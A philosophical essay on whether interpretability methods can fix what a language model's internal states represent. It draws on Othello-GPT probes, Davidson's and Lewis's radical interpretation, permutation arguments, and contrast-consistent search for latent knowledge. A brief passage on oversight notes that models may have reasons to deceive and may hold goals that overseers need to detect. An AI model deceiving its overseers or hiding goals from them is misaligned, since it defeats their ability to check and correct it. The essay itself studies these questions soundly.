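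They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map finds in it, because the map lets us control the network's output. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. If a child solves the matching task by the algorithm above, the child should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. The flexible maps for Pythia fail a similar test, because their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from the map's training data. Linear maps have done better elsewhere. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which such maps helped predict whether a model would still compare prices correctly when the currency changed to Turkish lira. Generalization gives us a reason other than taste to prefer one map to another, although several maps could generalize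 equally well.

Researchers may also be able to tell whether two networks work in the same way without describing how either works. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, neither resemblance should be consistently stronger, and the pair gets a score near 1.

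They tried this on 600 small networks built to run six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 across the four algorithms that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those and the two that count. On sentences like the one about Juana, models from the same family averaged 0.73 or 0.92, depending on the family, while pairs of one GPT-2 model and one Pythia model averaged 0.13. These results suggest that networks can differ objectively in how they compute, even if many descriptions fit each of them. They don't show what any of the states are about, since the method never assigns them a meaning.

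### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello-GPT shows how the choice of label can affect what researchers find. When Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs, linear probes did poorly, so they used non-linear probes, which are small neural networks themselves. This looked like evidence that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, then noticed neurons that became active on every other move. That led to probes that sort discs into "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player who moves next. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* gives the accuracy of each kind of probe:

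| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Even the 75% is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing each tile's most common state at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with what such simple information already predicts.

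The two sets of labels are interdefinable for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

m = t × c

and, because t × t is always 1,

c = t × m

A linear probe for color fails because the direction that marks a black disc on Black's turns marks a white disc on White's turns. Nanda confirmed this by training a linear probe on only one player's turns. It was nearly perfect on those turns, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once its answers were reversed. Nanda suspects the non-linear probe learned to combine "mine" with whose turn it was, which would mean the probe was computing the colors itself.

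The linearity of the encoding is evidence about the computation. A later layer can read a linearly encoded property with a single weighted sum, and shifting the activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions changed the network's predictions as reliably as the earlier, more elaborate interventions had. Because Othello's rules treat the colors alike, a network that tracks discs relative to the next player can also use the same weights for both sides.

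It is less clear what linearity shows about content. "Mine" and "black" differ in meaning, as "on the left" and "to the east" do, but on any one of Black's turns they apply to exactly the same discs. To conclude that the state means "mine", we need the further premise that a state's content is whatever the rest of the network can read from it most easily. *Emergent Linear Representations* also describes an imaginary neuron that shows why this premise needs defending. The neuron's activation equals the square of the distance between two objects, so it encodes squared distance linearly and distance non-linearly. We have to choose a quantity before we can call the encoding linear, so we can't infer from linearity alone which quantity the neuron represents.

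### What a unique computation would leave open

Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and showed that a network runs exactly one algorithm in exactly one place, its states could still be read in more than one way. Othello-GPT already comes close to this case in one respect. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a linear probe that read the board with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers deleted the directions it used, a newly trained probe got 33%, no better than chance with three labels. The network therefore seems to have only one linear record of the board at that layer. But the state we label "my disc on C5" could still be about a disc on F4, because rotating the board changes the labels without changing the directions.

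The results on XOR and on unrestricted state maps concern *computational indeterminacy*, the claim that no fact settles which algorithm a network runs. *Referential indeterminacy* is the claim that no fact settles what the network's states are about. Settling which algorithm the network runs would not settle reference, because interchange-intervention accuracy depends only on the network, the algorithm's variables and functions, and the map between them. If we use a permutation to reassign what the variables stand for outside the network, every swap still has the same result.

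In the matching task, Geiger and colleagues suggest that the variable F can mean that two faces have the same expression, but they first assume that the network's inputs represent faces. If the inputs represented coins lying heads or tails up, the same network could run the same algorithm with a state about coins. A state's causal role can explain how it gets its content from the inputs and outputs, but something else has to explain what the inputs and outputs represent. Geiger and colleagues explicitly set that question aside.

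Even which logic gate a unit computes can depend on what its states stand for. Suppose a unit is high only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if "high" stands for true, but "or" if "high" stands for false, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is true. We can't find out which value stands for true by measuring the unit. When Méloux and colleagues counted readings, they sensibly ignored those that differed only by such a swap of 0 and 1.

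Looking inside a network can rule out many readings. But Othello-GPT gets all its information about a particular game from the move tokens, so what its internal board states refer to depends partly on what those tokens refer to.

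## Radical interpretation and its constraints

Interpreting a person involves a circularity much like the one between Othello-GPT's board states and its move tokens. We learn what people believe largely from what they say, but we need some idea of what they believe to understand what they say. In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis each described how an interpreter could work out both a person's beliefs and the meanings of their words without knowing either at the start. Davidson called this *radical interpretation*.

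### Davidson's method

Davidson's interpreter starts by finding out which sentences a speaker holds true and in which circumstances. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, but Davidson argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that using it as evidence does not beg the question, because we can know that someone accepts a sentence without knowing what it means or which belief it expresses.

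Suppose that speakers of an unfamiliar language accept "Es regnet" when it is raining around them and reject it when it is dry. An interpreter might propose that a person's utterance of "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining near that person at the time. A *theory of truth* for the language is a finite set of rules that yields one such statement for every sentence. The format comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who assumed that we already had correct translations and used them to define truth. Davidson reversed this, as Flaten (2020) explains in *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation*. He took truth as already understood, required only that every statement be true, and expected the whole set to reveal what the sentences mean.

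A single true biconditional is weak evidence for a translation. "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green, but "grass is green" is a terrible translation. We can detect the mistake by checking other sentences. A rule that applies "weiß" to green things also implies that "Milch ist weiß" is true if and only if milk is green, and this biconditional is false because milk is white. Putnam's permutations pass even this test because they change all the rules together.

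The interpreter's main difficulty is that people accept a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are similar sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or may use "yawl" for boats that you call ketches. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible.

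Davidson generalizes this into a policy he calls charity. As far as possible, the interpreter should assign each sentence truth conditions that the interpreter believes hold when the speaker accepts it. The interpreter may also take into account simplicity, guesses about social influences, and mistakes that can be explained.

To include desires, Davidson borrowed from decision theory, which uses people's choices to infer how likely they think various outcomes are and how much they want them. Frank Ramsey's version relies on offering people gambles, but as Flaten notes, nobody can describe a gamble to a speaker whose language they don't yet understand. Davidson therefore started from which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, again without assuming what the sentences mean.

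### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) gives the interpreter much more to start with. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his brain works, his history and what he would have done in other circumstances. From these facts the interpreter has to derive Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and the meanings of his sentences. Six constraints connect the physical facts, the beliefs and desires, and the meanings.

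*Charity* connects Karl's attitudes to his life so far. He should come out as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis prefers a version that allows for differences between Karl's experiences and ours, rather than a cruder one that gives Karl our own beliefs because we think people ought to have them. There should be some method of reasoning that leads roughly to our beliefs when applied to our evidence, and roughly to Karl's when applied to his. There should also be some set of basic values that yields roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. Lewis requires only a rough match because Karl's upbringing may have made him quicker to generalize than we are, or taught him to like raw eel.

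*Rationalization* requires Karl's attitudes to give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, his beliefs and desires should make that a good thing. In decision theory's terms, what he does should have the highest expected utility of his options. An option's expected utility is the average desirability of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks they are. Lewis counts only bodily movements as what Karl does, so the interpreter may use the fact that Karl's fingers moved along a certain path, but not the fact that he signed a check, because signing already involves an intention.

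*Truthfulness* links Karl's attitudes to his language. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it unless a lion is present, and he should believe that one is when he hears it. He should also believe that the people he talks with do the same, and that they expect this of him or at least don't expect otherwise.

*Generativity* requires the meanings of sentences to follow from a finite set of rules, preferably simple ones. Under *manifestation*, the sentences Karl is disposed to utter should normally express his beliefs, unless he has some reason to deceive people or keep a secret. The *triangle principle* requires that when a sentence of Karl's means the same as one of ours, we attribute the same degree of belief to him whichever sentence we use to report the belief.

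Lewis treats Davidson's procedure as part of a longer one. The interpreter guesses Karl's beliefs by charity, uses the guess to tell when he is speaking sincerely, adjusts beliefs and meanings together, adds desires, and repeats the process until nothing changes. Lewis doubts that this is adequate because it neglects language as a social practice and how beliefs show in nonverbal behavior. He would rather first determine all of Karl's beliefs and desires from Karl's evidence and all his behavior, treating speech as just another kind of movement, and then work out what the sentences mean.

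### Four versions of charity

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides Davidson's principle of charity into coherence, which concerns how a speaker's attitudes fit together, and correspondence, which concerns how those attitudes fit the world. Other philosophers have proposed different things for charity to maximize, and a language model's mistake helps show how the proposals differ.

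Chalmers discusses an experiment on GPT-J, a language model. Researchers found that activations in a middle layer were especially important when the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They retrained that layer until the model tended to write "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. The obvious interpretation is that the model now falsely represents the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. A rival interpretation is that its "Eiffel Tower" state now refers to the Colosseum, which really is in Rome.

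*Truth charity* favors the assignment on which more of the model's beliefs are true. Suppose the model still gets nine other facts about the Eiffel Tower right, such as that it is made of iron and opened in 1889. The obvious interpretation makes nine of the ten beliefs true and the rival makes only one true, so truth charity favors attributing a mistake to the model. But all ten are true if "in Rome" applies to everything in Rome and also to the Eiffel Tower. Truth charity alone would favor that contrived reading, so we would need another constraint, such as simplicity, to reject it.

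Timothy Williamson argues that the interpreter should maximize knowledge instead. On his view, the contrived reading has no advantage on these ten beliefs. It makes the belief about Rome true, but the researchers chose "Rome" without trying to match any fact about the tower, so the belief would be true only by luck and, on most accounts, wouldn't be knowledge.

Under Richard Grandy's principle of humanity (1973), an interpreter should prefer assignments on which the subject's beliefs, desires and surroundings are related much as ours are, even if that means attributing an error we can understand over a truth we can't. Byrne's *Interpretivism* reports Simon Blackburn's summary that humanity maximizes intelligibility where charity maximizes truth. If GPT-J had learned from guidebooks that all put the tower in Rome, we would have made the same mistake in its place, so the principle would readily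 allow the error. The edited model is a harder case because its original training text gave it no reason to say "Rome". Its error is intelligible only if we think of the edit as something like tampering with a person's memory. Grandy's principle therefore makes a model's history relevant even when two models give the same answers.

An interpreter applying *rationality charity* checks whether the model's beliefs and actions are reasonable, which they can be even if the beliefs are false. Advising a tourist to fly to Rome makes sense for a system that believes the Eiffel Tower is there, so the advice supports the obvious interpretation that the edited model has this belief. However, Chalmers notes that the model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", though a reasonable believer would make that connection. The interpreter might therefore attribute something narrower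 than a belief, such as an association that works only when the tower's name comes first.

### Charity as a method and as part of what content is

An engineer could use charity as a rule of thumb. Models that learn from mostly accurate text usually get simple facts right, so the engineer can sensibly start by assuming that a model's states are accurate. If that assumption is wrong about a particular model, better evidence would correct it.

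Davidson makes the stronger claim that charity is not optional, and that it makes no sense to worry that it might lead us into massive error. He argues that we can't identify anything as a mistake until we have matched most of the sentences a speaker accepts with sentences we accept. On this view, charity is part of what determines content, so if a model seemed wrong about nearly everything, we would have to conclude that we had misinterpreted it.

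Byrne attributes to Davidson a form of interpretationism on which, as a matter of principle, people believe exactly what an ideal interpreter would judge them to believe. Byrne points out that this doesn't explain belief in terms of anything more basic, because the interpreter also has beliefs. The theory therefore leaves unanswered part of the question of how a neural network can represent anything, since it starts with an interpreter who already represents things.

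Lewis asks how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He says explicitly that he is not asking how we could find out about Karl. His theory therefore does not need an interpreter, which serves only to dramatize the question.

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott defends Lewis against critics who overlook this difference. According to Elliott, Lewis thought that beliefs and desires were inner physical states that cause behavior. Common-sense psychology describes the role of each such state, meaning its typical causes and effects, and an inner state counts as a particular belief if it comes close enough to playing that belief's role. Charity and rationalization are ways of describing these roles. Elliott adds that Lewis never required the interpretation that makes Karl as rational as possible. According to common sense, people are fairly reasonable but make mistakes,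 so an interpretation on which Karl never makes any would fit common sense badly.

"Typically" here means typically for Karl's kind. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, compares Karl to a pocket calculator. In one mass-produced model, a certain hardware state means that the number 6099241494 is stored in register 17. If one calculator has a defect that changes what this state does, the state still means the same thing, because of its role in all the others. Similarly, a state of Karl's could be the belief that he is a fool because it plays the right role in other people, even if it doesn't play that role in him.

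It is hard to say what kind a language model belongs to. Two networks with different random starting weights may have no internal states in common, so the kind might include only copies of one network. If the edited GPT-J belongs to the same kind as its unedited copies, its "Rome" state is still about Rome, and its answer is a mistake. Lewis anticipated a version of this problem when he allowed that people's brains might differ so much that Karl's kind contained only Karl and the ways he might have been.

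Lewis's later work has a more exact principle, which Elliott reconstructs. Let P give the probabilities that Karl assigns to the ways the world could be, and let U give the value he places on each. An inner state has the content ⟨P, U⟩ only if, for any evidence e, it would turn into a state that

- has the content ⟨P(· | e), U⟩, where P(· | e) is the result of updating P on e, and
- causes whatever behavior has the highest expected utility given those probabilities and values.

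Suppose we think Karl values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 7 whatever the weather, and getting wet at 0. If he thinks the chance of rain is 20%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is more than 7, so he should leave it. If seeing dark clouds would raise his estimate to 60%, leaving it would then be worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4, so he should take it. Our interpretation fits only if Karl leaves the umbrella at home today and would have taken it had he seen dark clouds.

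Critics often assume that charity tests Karl's attitudes against the evidence he actually had, and that rationalization separately tests them against what he actually did. Elliott objects that neither test would then cover what Karl would have done if he had seen clouds that never appeared. Such dispositions matter because someone can be afraid of clowns without ever meeting one. They are also unusually easy to study in a language model, since we can give the same network a different prompt and see what it does.

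### What the constraints leave open

Davidson expected several interpretations to fit all the evidence, though he thought there would be fewer than Quine's method allowed. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, explains why Davidson counted this as indeterminacy and not just underdetermination. Davidson held that meaning is essentially public, so a radical interpreter can learn everything there is to know about what someone means. If two theories fit all the evidence available to the interpreter equally well, then neither misses any fact about what the person means.

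To show that this is harmless, Davidson compared it to measuring temperature. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, but nobody infers that its freezing point is indeterminate. He made the same point about the strength of desires. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 describe how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 describe it equally well. Multiplying the first set by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second, and the middle option is still exactly halfway between the other two.

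The comparison with temperature scales works better for some rival assignments of reference than for others. Putnam's permutations preserve the truth value of every sentence in every possible world, as a change of scale preserves the facts about temperature. Davidson accepted that no fact settles what individual words refer to, because he thought reference was only a device for working out when sentences are true. But whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature is in error can depend on whether we read it as being about the bridge or about pictures, so choosing between these readings is not like choosing a temperature scale.

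It is also unclear whether the interpreter's evidence includes everything relevant. Gross reports that Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig found no persuasive argument in Davidson's work that it does. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* argues that much of Davidson's philosophy starts from a view of the mind that his account of interpretation does nothing to support. Gross defends Davidson against the objection that people know their own minds without studying their own behavior, since knowing something in another way doesn't mean there is more to know. But he suggests that psycholinguistics and neuroscience might produce evidence about meaning that is unavailable to Davidson's interpreter. A network's activations would also be unavailable, so Davidson's conclusion that two readings are equally correct does not automatically apply once we can look inside the network.

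Lewis distinguishes three ways interpretation could be indeterminate. He concedes that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what their parts mean, at least if generativity is the only constraint on the parts. He also accepts that when no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still differ on beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of sentences. If someone proved that the constraints on his list allowed this, he would conclude that the list was incomplete.

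Lewis admits that this is a statement of faith by labeling it "Credo". It makes his position hard to refute, because any example of two perfect but conflicting interpretations would become a reason to look for another constraint. In 1983 he did say that if the best schemes tied, Karl's attitudes would be indeterminate wherever the schemes conflicted. We could then attribute to Karl only what all the schemes agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them assigns.

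Elliott describes how Lewis also compared contents to temperatures but drew a different lesson. We use numbers to keep track of how temperatures are related, and we use contents to keep track of the causes and effects of inner states. Many numerical scales would work, so we have to choose a unit and a zero point. Many assignments of content would likewise fit the causal roles, so Lewis chooses among them using what he calls principles of humanity. These rule out attributing, for example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud, and they count against bizarrely gerrymandered contents. The idea of counting against such contents became influential in its own right.

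### From Karl to a neural network

Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his project, because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers points out that we come much closer with AI systems. He proposes *computational interpretation*, which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. The task is to derive the network's *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing or desiring that something is so.

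Chalmers calls the ideal result a *thought log*, a continuous record of the system's attitudes. In his short chess example, the log shows that the system aims to win, judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal, and makes it. A fuller log would also record the reasons behind each attitude and the mechanisms that produce it.

No thought log could be complete, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on forever. Chalmers suggests recording only the most significant attitudes, or those that are active at the time. In a network, he expects active judgments to be in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights. He uses "attitude" broadly enough to cover a thermostat that represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70, so thought logging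 doesn't depend on whether networks have minds. But it still needs a theory of what gives states their content, and he acknowledges that nobody has a complete one.

Among Lewis's constraints, generativity is probably the easiest to apply to a network. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to identify names in a model's activations, another to identify countries, and a third to determine which name goes with which country. Together the probes can produce "Greg lives in Italy" and similar sentences for other names and countries. The probes thus provide a finite set of rules for reading many states, much as Lewis wanted for Karl's sentences.

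We can also apply Manifestation and the triangle principle, with some caution. If we read a belief from a model's activations and its output contradicts that belief, we may have misread the activations or misunderstood the output, or the model may be insincere. Under Manifestation, we can take speech at face value only when there is no special reason for deception. People who oversee AI systems are often trying to find out whether there is such a reason, so they cannot assume there is none. Language models also write many sentences they need not believe, such as dialogue for a fictional character.

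Charity about beliefs carries over to a model if we can say what its evidence is, which might include its training text as well as the current prompt. Charity about desires is harder to justify. Lewis assumed that Karl's basic values were roughly like ours, which is reasonable for another human being. We have less reason to assume this of a network, and doing so could make us overlook the goals that an overseer most needs to detect.

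Rationalization was designed for creatures with bodies. When Karl believes there is a lion nearby, he shouts and runs, and the running helps show that his belief is about lions and not just about the word "lion". A chatbot only produces text, and we could explain all of it by supposing that the chatbot wants to produce likely text and has accurate beliefs about which text is likely. We could also explain its advice about Rome by supposing that it wants to help a tourist and has a false belief about a tower. Giving the chatbot control of a robot would provide more behavior to explain, although its commands to the robot might still be strings of tokens.

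Lewis's truthfulness constraint applies only if Karl belongs to a community of speakers, wants to speak truly, and has beliefs about what other speakers do and expect. A chatbot does converse with people, and its words may get their meanings from the people whose writing it learned from, but the constraint would apply only if the chatbot itself had the right beliefs and desires about its conversations. The constraint is even less useful for interpreting the chatbot's internal states, because a feature in the middle of a network isn't a word that anyone uses to communicate. Charity and rationalization therefore have to be the main constraints on what such a feature is about.

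## Whether charity selects one set of referents

An interpretationist could argue as follows that charity settles what a network's features are about:

1. Some of the network's internal states are beliefs, or are enough like beliefs for charity to apply to them.
2. The correct assignment of referents is the one on which those beliefs do best by charity's standard.
3. By that standard, one assignment does better than all its rivals.
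4. Therefore, the network's states have the referents that this assignment gives them.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts its conclusion has to reject a premise. The easiest premise to test is that one assignment is better than all its rivals, because we can try different standards on assignments we already know to be rivals.

### Truth charity and permuted assignments

By the standard of truth charity, a permuted assignment always ties with the original, because Putnam's permutations leave every truth value unchanged.

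On the obvious interpretation, the edited GPT-J has nine true beliefs about the Eiffel Tower and one false belief, that the tower is in Rome. A second interpretation swaps the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum throughout. The model's "Eiffel Tower" state then refers to the Colosseum, its "made of iron" state applies to the Colosseum but not to the tower, and its "in Rome" state applies to the tower but not to the Colosseum. Truth charity counted against changing the referent of the "Eiffel Tower" state alone, but it cannot count against changing the other states to match, because the same nine beliefs are still true and the same one is still false.

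An interpreter might give extra weight to beliefs about obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room. If the weight is attached to the internal state regardless of what the state is about, it stays the same when we permute the referents, and the assignments still tie. If the weight depends on what the belief is about, a permuted assignment may score lower, because it can turn a belief about a nearby chair into a belief about something far away. In that case, a preference for nearby objects breaks the tie, rather than truth.

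In *Eligibility and inscrutability*, Robert Williams (2007) treats the permutation problem as a fundamental challenge to interpretationism, including Davidson's and Lewis's versions. If the best interpretation fixes what a name like "London" refers to, and many permuted interpretations are equally good, then no fact settles what "London" refers to.

Charity might work better if it maximizes knowledge instead of truth. Siantonas (2023) proposes that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which the agent is best disposed to know things. If knowledge requires only a true belief that could not easily have been false, permuted assignments still tie with the original, because they make the same beliefs true in every possible world. If knowing something about an object also requires causal contact with it, that requirement rules out most permuted assignments, but then causal contact,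 rather than charity, selects the referent.

### Coherence and contrast-consistent search

Coherence is a weaker standard than truth, since it requires only that beliefs fit together. For every way the world could have been, there is a coherent set of beliefs that would then be true. So we can't tell from coherence alone whether a system's beliefs describe our world or one in which Napoleon won at Waterloo. Coherence also doesn't rule out permutations of the referents, because these leave all the logical relations between beliefs unchanged.

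Some interpretability researchers hoped that coherence would be enough to find out what a model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a model are likely to share. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without telling it any right answers. It starts from questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from each, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "No" (x⁻). The researchers record the model's activations on both texts and subtract the average for each ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimizes the sum of two losses:

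consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the method also needs the confidence loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The team also tried to lower the models' accuracy by starting prompts with wrongly answered questions. This reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the probe's accuracy on that model. The probes therefore seemed able to extract information about what is true from a model's activations even when its output is false.

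Coherence alone can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because reversing all of a perfectly consistent probe's answers would leave its loss unchanged. When Burns and colleagues evaluated the probes, they chose whichever direction gave more accurate answers, which is a small application of truth charity. They also describe a way to use conjunctions to choose the direction without labels.

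Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes much further. Let h be any function that gives each question q the value 0 or 1, and consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then

consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence loss = [min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}]² = 0

The second line holds because, for every q, either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is 0. Neither loss can be negative, so this probe is optimal whatever h is. A probe that answered yes to exactly the questions with an even number of letters would do as well as one that always gave the right answer.

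The theorem shows that such probes exist, but a simple probe might not be able to match them, or training might not find them. The team therefore ran experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, T5-11B, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They used film reviews, questions about short passages, and texts to sort by topic. They trained probes with 50 random seeds for each method, and compared CCS with two methods that find prominent differences among activations without using coherence.

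In one experiment, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On film reviews with Chinchilla, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy, or chance, at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to identify the added word, with 100% accuracy. In another experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and a sentence after each review gave her randomly chosen opinion of it. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. A probe trained with the right answers still worked, so the activations did contain the information.

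These effects were weaker in some settings. The T5 model trained to follow instructions showed a clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. When Chinchilla sorted texts by topic, the random words often did not stop the probes from finding the right answer. Still, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS usually agreed with a method that ignores coherence, which suggests that CCS had succeeded mostly because the right answers were prominent in the activations.

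"Alice's opinion" may also be the wrong label for what these probes found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the prompt used the same word twice, since "Alice thinks it is positive" and "I think it is positive" share their last word. We could test this by having Alice say she loved the film instead. But they expect a deeper problem to remain even if researchers add more coherence conditions, because the beliefs of a character the model is simulating can also be coherent.

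### Four criteria for a belief

An interpretationist can reply that charity has always required more than coherence. Davidson also required beliefs to fit the world, and Lewis required them to make sense of a person's actions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) combines these ideas into four criteria for when a language model's internal state counts as belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

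| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true |
| Coherence | It treats negations, combinations and paraphrases consistently | It treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | One direction in activation space works for both cities and numbers |
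| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | When researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, the model recommends a newspaper in the rain |

Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly connect accuracy with the principle of charity. Uniformity has less to do with philosophical theories of belief. They include it because a state we had to read differently for every subject would be of little use to us. They expect better methods of reading states to make uniformity easier to satisfy.

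In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to language models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, which carries activations from layer to layer, and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

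Research using a different method also points to moderate coherence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou report that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, so this does not show that models lack beliefs. On balance, these results support the premise that some of a network's states are enough like beliefs for charity to apply.

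The criteria can also conflict. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes an internal direction that predicts whether a model will take back a wrong answer. It tends to mark answers as correct when models stand by them, even if the answers are wrong, and steering along it changes whether models retract. This state does well on use but poorly on accuracy. Someone who gives more weight to use will prefer to call it a false belief that the answer is correct, while someone who gives more weight to accuracy will prefer to read it as something closer to a commitment to the answer.

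None of this rules out permuted assignments of referents. The researchers label "Paris is the capital of France" as true because they know what the English sentence means, and then test whether an internal state tracks its truth. Permuted assignments give every sentence the same truth value, so a state that meets the four criteria under one assignment meets them under all. The criteria can identify a belief without determining whether the part of it that we label "Paris" refers to Paris.

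### Truth, common opinion and what a character believes

We might still use the four criteria to choose between more ordinary rival interpretations. For example, a state that seems to mean "this is true" could instead mean "most people believe this" or "the character who is speaking believes this".

Testing probes on negated sentences revealed one such confusion. Azaria and Mitchell had judged their truth probes by accuracy alone, on datasets that contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes on another model and added negated sentences. On common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% on the negated sentences, even when the training data included some other negated sentences. A probe that ignored the word "not" would do even worse: if it were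 right about 80% of plain sentences, it would be right about only 20% of their negations. They also trained probes with CCS, which had very low loss but accuracies between 50% and 57%.

Coherence is useful here because it requires a probe to handle negations, which some earlier probes failed to do. *Truth is Universal* presents a classifier as a response to this failure, and reports that it distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

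Common opinion is harder to separate from truth. Researchers can measure accuracy only on statements they can label with confidence. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, this excludes claims like "humans have free will" and leaves mostly settled facts, which the scientific community also accepts. Most people's opinions about such facts are reasonably consistent and cover many subjects. A model trained to predict what people write could also use a record of what they think. A state that meant "most people believe this" could therefore meet all four criteria.

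Common misconceptions can help us distinguish a state that tracks truth from one that tracks common opinion. If a state marks "We use only 10% of our brains" as false, and marks truths that few people know as true, it isn't tracking common opinion. If it marks the misconception as true, it might be a mistaken belief about brains or an accurate record of what people think. Truth charity favors the second reading because it avoids attributing an error, and it would do so for every popular misconception in the model's training text. An interpreter who followed it could conclude that the model had no false beliefs about the world, only because they had interpreted its states as records of what people think.

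Characters' beliefs raise the same problem, and there is good evidence that models represent them. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that some attention heads mainly encode what is true in a story, while others also encode what a character believes. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that models that process video have heads that encode a character's beliefs.

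Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined how models keep belief and reality apart. When a text states that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, capable models answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. The models seem to store both colors in the same kind of slot, rather than in separate states for Anna's beliefs and the facts, and a separate mechanism selects the color that the question calls for. When the researchers located the slot with questions about belief and then intervened on it during questions about reality, the answer moved 87–95% of the way to the new value, depending on the model. An interpreter could learn from the slot which color is involved, but would also have to examine the selecting mechanism to learn whether that color is a fact about the cup or something Anna believes.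 "True" and "Anna believes" may therefore be the wrong labels for any single feature.

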